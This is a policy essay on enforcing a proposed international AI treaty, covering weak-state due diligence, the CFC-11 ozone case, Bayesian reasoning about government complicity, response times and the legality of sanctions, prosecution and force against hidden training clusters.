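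The two opinions differ on how much to allow for weak states. The climate opinion makes a state's capabilities a key factor, so a rich country with a developed bureaucracy must do more than a poor one. The seabed chamber held rich and poor sponsors to the same general standard. It warned that companies would otherwise set up in poor countries to escape strict controls, creating sponsoring states "of convenience". That danger seems greater for AI, since a developer can rent chips abroad more easily than a mining company can move a ship. An AI treaty should therefore set the same minimum for every party that hosts a covered cluster, and help the poorer ones to meet it. Under either standard, the United States would struggle to use a shortage of inspectors as an excuse, because Congress could afford to hire more.

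### The gap in the law

A diligent state may owe nothing for the harm its companies do. In the seabed case, the chamber rejected some governments' argument that the sponsoring state should cover whatever a bankrupt contractor could not pay. It accepted that some damage might go uncompensated, and suggested that the seabed authority set up a trust fund for such damage. Even a careless sponsor is liable only if someone proves that its carelessness caused the damage.

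A fund could help after an oil spill or the pollution of a seabed, but not after the catastrophe that the MIRI draft is meant to prevent. For AI, the more serious gap is therefore in what other states may do beforehand. Under the rules drafted by the International Law Commission, a state can suspend its own obligations towards another as a countermeasure only if the other has committed a wrongful act, and countermeasures can never include force. A diligent government has committed no wrongful act, so other states could take only steps that were lawful anyway, such as refusing to sell it chips when no trade agreement requires the sale.

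Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can demand extra monitoring, require a party to give up hardware or call for sanctions, but only after it determines that someone has violated the agreement. A diligent government could argue that no party had violated it. Yet Article XII, which authorises sabotage and airstrikes, applies to any "State or other actor" and doesn't require the government to be at fault. The draft should let the council order the milder measures without blaming anyone.

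Without a treaty, the duty might be weaker still. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* quotes a description of how the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law on cyberattacks, understood due diligence online. They recognised no duty to prevent harmful operations or monitor for them, and a state had to act only if it knew about an operation. If courts treated AI training the same way, a government could avoid responsibility by not monitoring its companies. A treaty therefore needs an explicit duty to monitor.

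Advisory opinions are not binding and do not change policy quickly. Tabak (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, found that concrete policy advances had been limited since the climate opinion.

### How the world caught the return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, provides the best example of private companies violating a treaty and a government later helping to repair the violation. The treaty led to a worldwide end by 2010 to the production of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas used to make insulating foam. China had announced that it stopped production in 2007, and the treaty's fund had agreed to pay $150 million to close Chinese CFC factories.

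In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that CFC-11 was disappearing from the atmosphere too slowly. Emissions in 2014 to 2016 were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, higher than the 2002 to 2012 average, according to Axios' *Abrupt turnaround* (2021). That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted making foam with CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

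A year after the first report, another team used air samples from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei, the provinces where officials had protected factories during the clean-air campaign. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case* attributes roughly half of the global increase to illegal production in eastern China. Scientists could not locate the rest with confidence, partly because monitoring stations cover only some industrial regions.

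China announced new inspections and cracked down on illegal CFC-11 production. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang fined a foam company 700,000 yuan for using CFC-11 and sentenced its legal representative to ten months in prison. Global emissions had already fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008 to 2012, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) reports that emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below their level before the illegal production began.

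The crackdown may not be the only reason production fell. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) estimate that production in eastern China declined during 2017 and 2018, so some factories may have stopped before Montzka's report. The study also estimates that eastern China's stock of unreleased CFC-11, much of it in foam, was up to 112,000 tonnes larger in 2019 than before 2013. That is more than twice the world's emissions in 2019, and it will leak out over decades. Still, the study found that the world had probably avoided a substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer.

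Repair was possible mainly because the harm was slow. About five years passed between the start of the rise and the first report, and tracing the source took another year, but a few years of extra emissions made only a small difference to a recovery that takes most of a century. Independent measurement mattered almost as much. Foreign scientists could sample the air over the Pacific without Beijing's permission, and measurements from the same instruments later confirmed that emissions had fallen.

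It also helped that the Chinese government had little to lose. Foam makers could switch to legal chemicals at a modest extra cost, and no ministry depended on CFC-11. Other countries could ask for enforcement without first settling whether officials had known about the factories.

An AI treaty would have few of these advantages. At the training speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 28 hours, and the run would leave no trace in the air for a foreign laboratory to measure. A government might also want to keep an illegally trained model, while it was never likely to want to keep illegal insulating foam.

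### Telling a weak government from a guilty one

Suppose American intelligence finds a hidden cluster in another country and tells the host government, which does nothing. The host may be protecting the project, or it may lack the police, legal powers or engineers to raid the site. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the inaction should count against the host.

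Assume that before the warning there was a 20% chance that the government backed the cluster. If it did, there is only a 10% chance that it would raid the site, perhaps for show. If an innocent government would raid with probability *r*, the chance that the government is guilty when no raid takes place is:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × (1 − *r*))

| What happens after the warning | Capable state (*r* = 70%) | Weak state (*r* = 20%) |
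|---|---|---|
| No raid | 43% chance the government backs the cluster | 22% |
| Raid | 3% | 11% |

The lack of a raid more than doubles the suspicion of a capable state but barely changes the suspicion of a weak one, because an innocent government in a weak state would probably have done nothing either. Three missed raids in a row, if they were independent, would raise the suspicion of a weak state only to 26%, and it would take ten to pass 43%.

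A dishonest government can therefore get some cover from weak enforcement. If it keeps its inspectorate small, other states learn less from its failures, and under the climate opinion its limited means may also lower the legal standard it has to meet. Peer reviews of enforcement would help by giving other governments an estimate of *r* before a crisis.

Foreign governments could also ask for something that depends more on willingness than capacity, such as admitting their inspectors. A weak government can do that much more easily than it can organise a raid. Suppose an innocent government would agree 95% of the time and a guilty one 30% of the time. If the weak state in the example refused, the chance that it was guilty would rise from 22% to about 80%. If it agreed, the chance would fall to 8%. These figures are invented, and an innocent democracy might be slow to agree because a court had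 to approve the visit.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the MIRI draft from If Anyone Builds It, requires a party that discovers an illegal training run to halt and report it. A government that does so promptly gives good evidence of its honesty, so other parties should avoid punishing it for the report.

Courts allow some inference of this kind. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of its territory did not prove that it knew about the mines, but that Britain could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because it could not investigate there itself. The Court found Albania responsible for not warning the ships. However, it required evidence that left no room for reasonable doubt, and a 43% suspicion falls far short of that standard.

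### How quickly other states could respond

The time available to stop a training run depends on the size of the cluster. Seventeen H100s need almost two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so once they were found, even a slow response might come in time. A large cluster is easier to find but leaves little time. Under the MIRI draft, a party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then called an inspection at once, the host would have another 24 hours to open the site. About 1,900 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in those six days.

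The table gives rough estimates for the main responses, assuming that someone has already located the cluster.

| Response | Time to take effect | Could it stop a run in progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Building up the host's regulator | Years | No |
| Sending specialists at the host's request | Hours to days | Yes |
| Economic sanctions | Months to years | Rarely |
| Prosecution in another country | Years | No |
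| Stopping chip sales | Months | No |
| Closing a cloud account | Minutes | Yes, if the provider cooperates |
| Sabotage or an airstrike | Hours to months | Yes, with serious risks |

### Help or punishment

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether to help or punish states that break treaties. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most violations to unclear wording, a lack of capacity or the time new rules take to change behaviour. They recommended clarification, technical help and persuasion because sanctions are expensive and governments seldom agree to impose them.

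George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance was common largely because most treaties asked governments to do little they would not have done anyway. When a treaty requires a real sacrifice, governments gain more by cheating, and only a heavier penalty will deter them.

The CFC-11 case looks like a success for the Chayes approach, since the parties asked China for information and action rather than imposing sanctions. Downs and his colleagues could answer that by 2018 China had little to lose by giving up CFC-11. An AI treaty would require its members to give up a great deal, so their argument is the stronger one for any government tempted to cheat. But they treat the state as a single actor that chooses whether to comply, and a penalty does little for an understaffed ministry, except perhaps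 persuade the cabinet to give it more money. It would be sensible to offer help with a deadline, then impose penalties if the government doesn't use the help.

Neither sanctions nor training a new inspectorate would work within days. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran did not agree to the main limits until July 2015. Training an inspectorate would also take years.

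Emergency help can be much faster. In October 1977, hijackers took a Lufthansa airliner to Mogadishu, and Somalia let a West German police unit storm it. The unit freed all the remaining hostages five days after the hijacking began. An AI treaty could provide for similar help by keeping a team of engineers and police on call and having each party agree in advance on how to admit them. The host's own officers would enter the building and cut the power, while the foreign engineers preserved the logs. This response would be quick and lawful, and how the host government answered the offer of help would help show whether it was innocent.

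### Prosecution and supply cut-offs

Another country could prosecute the people responsible if its law covered conduct abroad, but it would first have to get custody of them. The United States charged Li Fangwei but never brought him before an American court. China's law forbids extraditing its own citizens, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. A treaty could require each party to either extradite suspects or try them at home, as the 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking does.

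Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could explore making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. That would show how seriously the parties took the danger, but neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court. A trial would also come after the violation, so it could deter only later ones.

Stopping chip sales is simpler because governments can do it without proving anyone's guilt. It limits how large a project can grow and gives the host government a reason to act, but it doesn't affect chips the developer already has. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can cut off access, so treaty members should be able to reach the provider's staff at any hour.

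### Force against a state that cannot act

Article XII of the MIRI draft allows cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes as a last resort. Except in emergencies, parties must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Any force must be necessary and proportionate and must stop once the danger is over. A party that uses force must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending the action.

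Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. All three were attacks on a government's own programme, so none is a precedent for attacking a company that its own government is trying to stop.

A closer precedent dates from 1837, when American sympathisers were using a steamboat, the *Caroline*, to supply rebels in Canada, although the United States was officially neutral. British forces crossed into New York, set the boat on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. In the dispute that followed, the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, set out a test that lawyers still use. It allows self-defence across a border only when the need is "instant, overwhelming" and leaves no other choice.

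The United States and some other countries now argue that a state may defend itself on another country's territory if that country's government is "unwilling or unable" to stop an attack launched from it. The United States used this argument in 2014 to justify strikes on Islamic State in Syria, and the Syrian government rejected it. Many lawyers and governments object that the argument punishes a country for being weak and lets the state using force decide which governments are unable.

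The International Court of Justice has given the doctrine little support. In 2005 it rejected Uganda's claim that it had acted in self-defence in Congo against rebels based there, because the rebels' attacks were not attributable to the Congolese state. The Court also declined to treat the Congolese government's failure to stop the rebels as toleration, noting how remote the area was. It left open whether a large enough attack by private forces could justify self-defence.

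Even supporters of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine would have trouble applying it to a training run. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a company training a model has not attacked anyone. The draft treats the danger as so large and fast that states must act before any harm occurs, which stretches the doctrine well beyond its use against armed groups.

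Consent would be a better legal basis. Parties to the draft agree not to treat a measured protective action as aggression, so a state that joined would have accepted some risk of force. The African Union's founding treaty similarly lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, though it has never used that power. But a government could still dispute whether a particular strike was measured, and countries outside the treaty would not have consented. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself, just as either could block an inspection.

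The Security Council could authorise force with far less legal doubt. It can meet within hours, but it may take much longer to agree on military action. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened in August 1990, but did not authorise force until almost four months later. Any permanent member could also veto the decision.

An airstrike could end a training run the same day a government ordered the strike, if it hit the right target and nobody had copied the model elsewhere. But in the weak state described above, there would still be a 78% chance that the strike hit the territory of an innocent government. A strike on a nuclear power could start the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Force is most practical against weak countries, but there a team invited by the government could often cut the electricity just as quickly.
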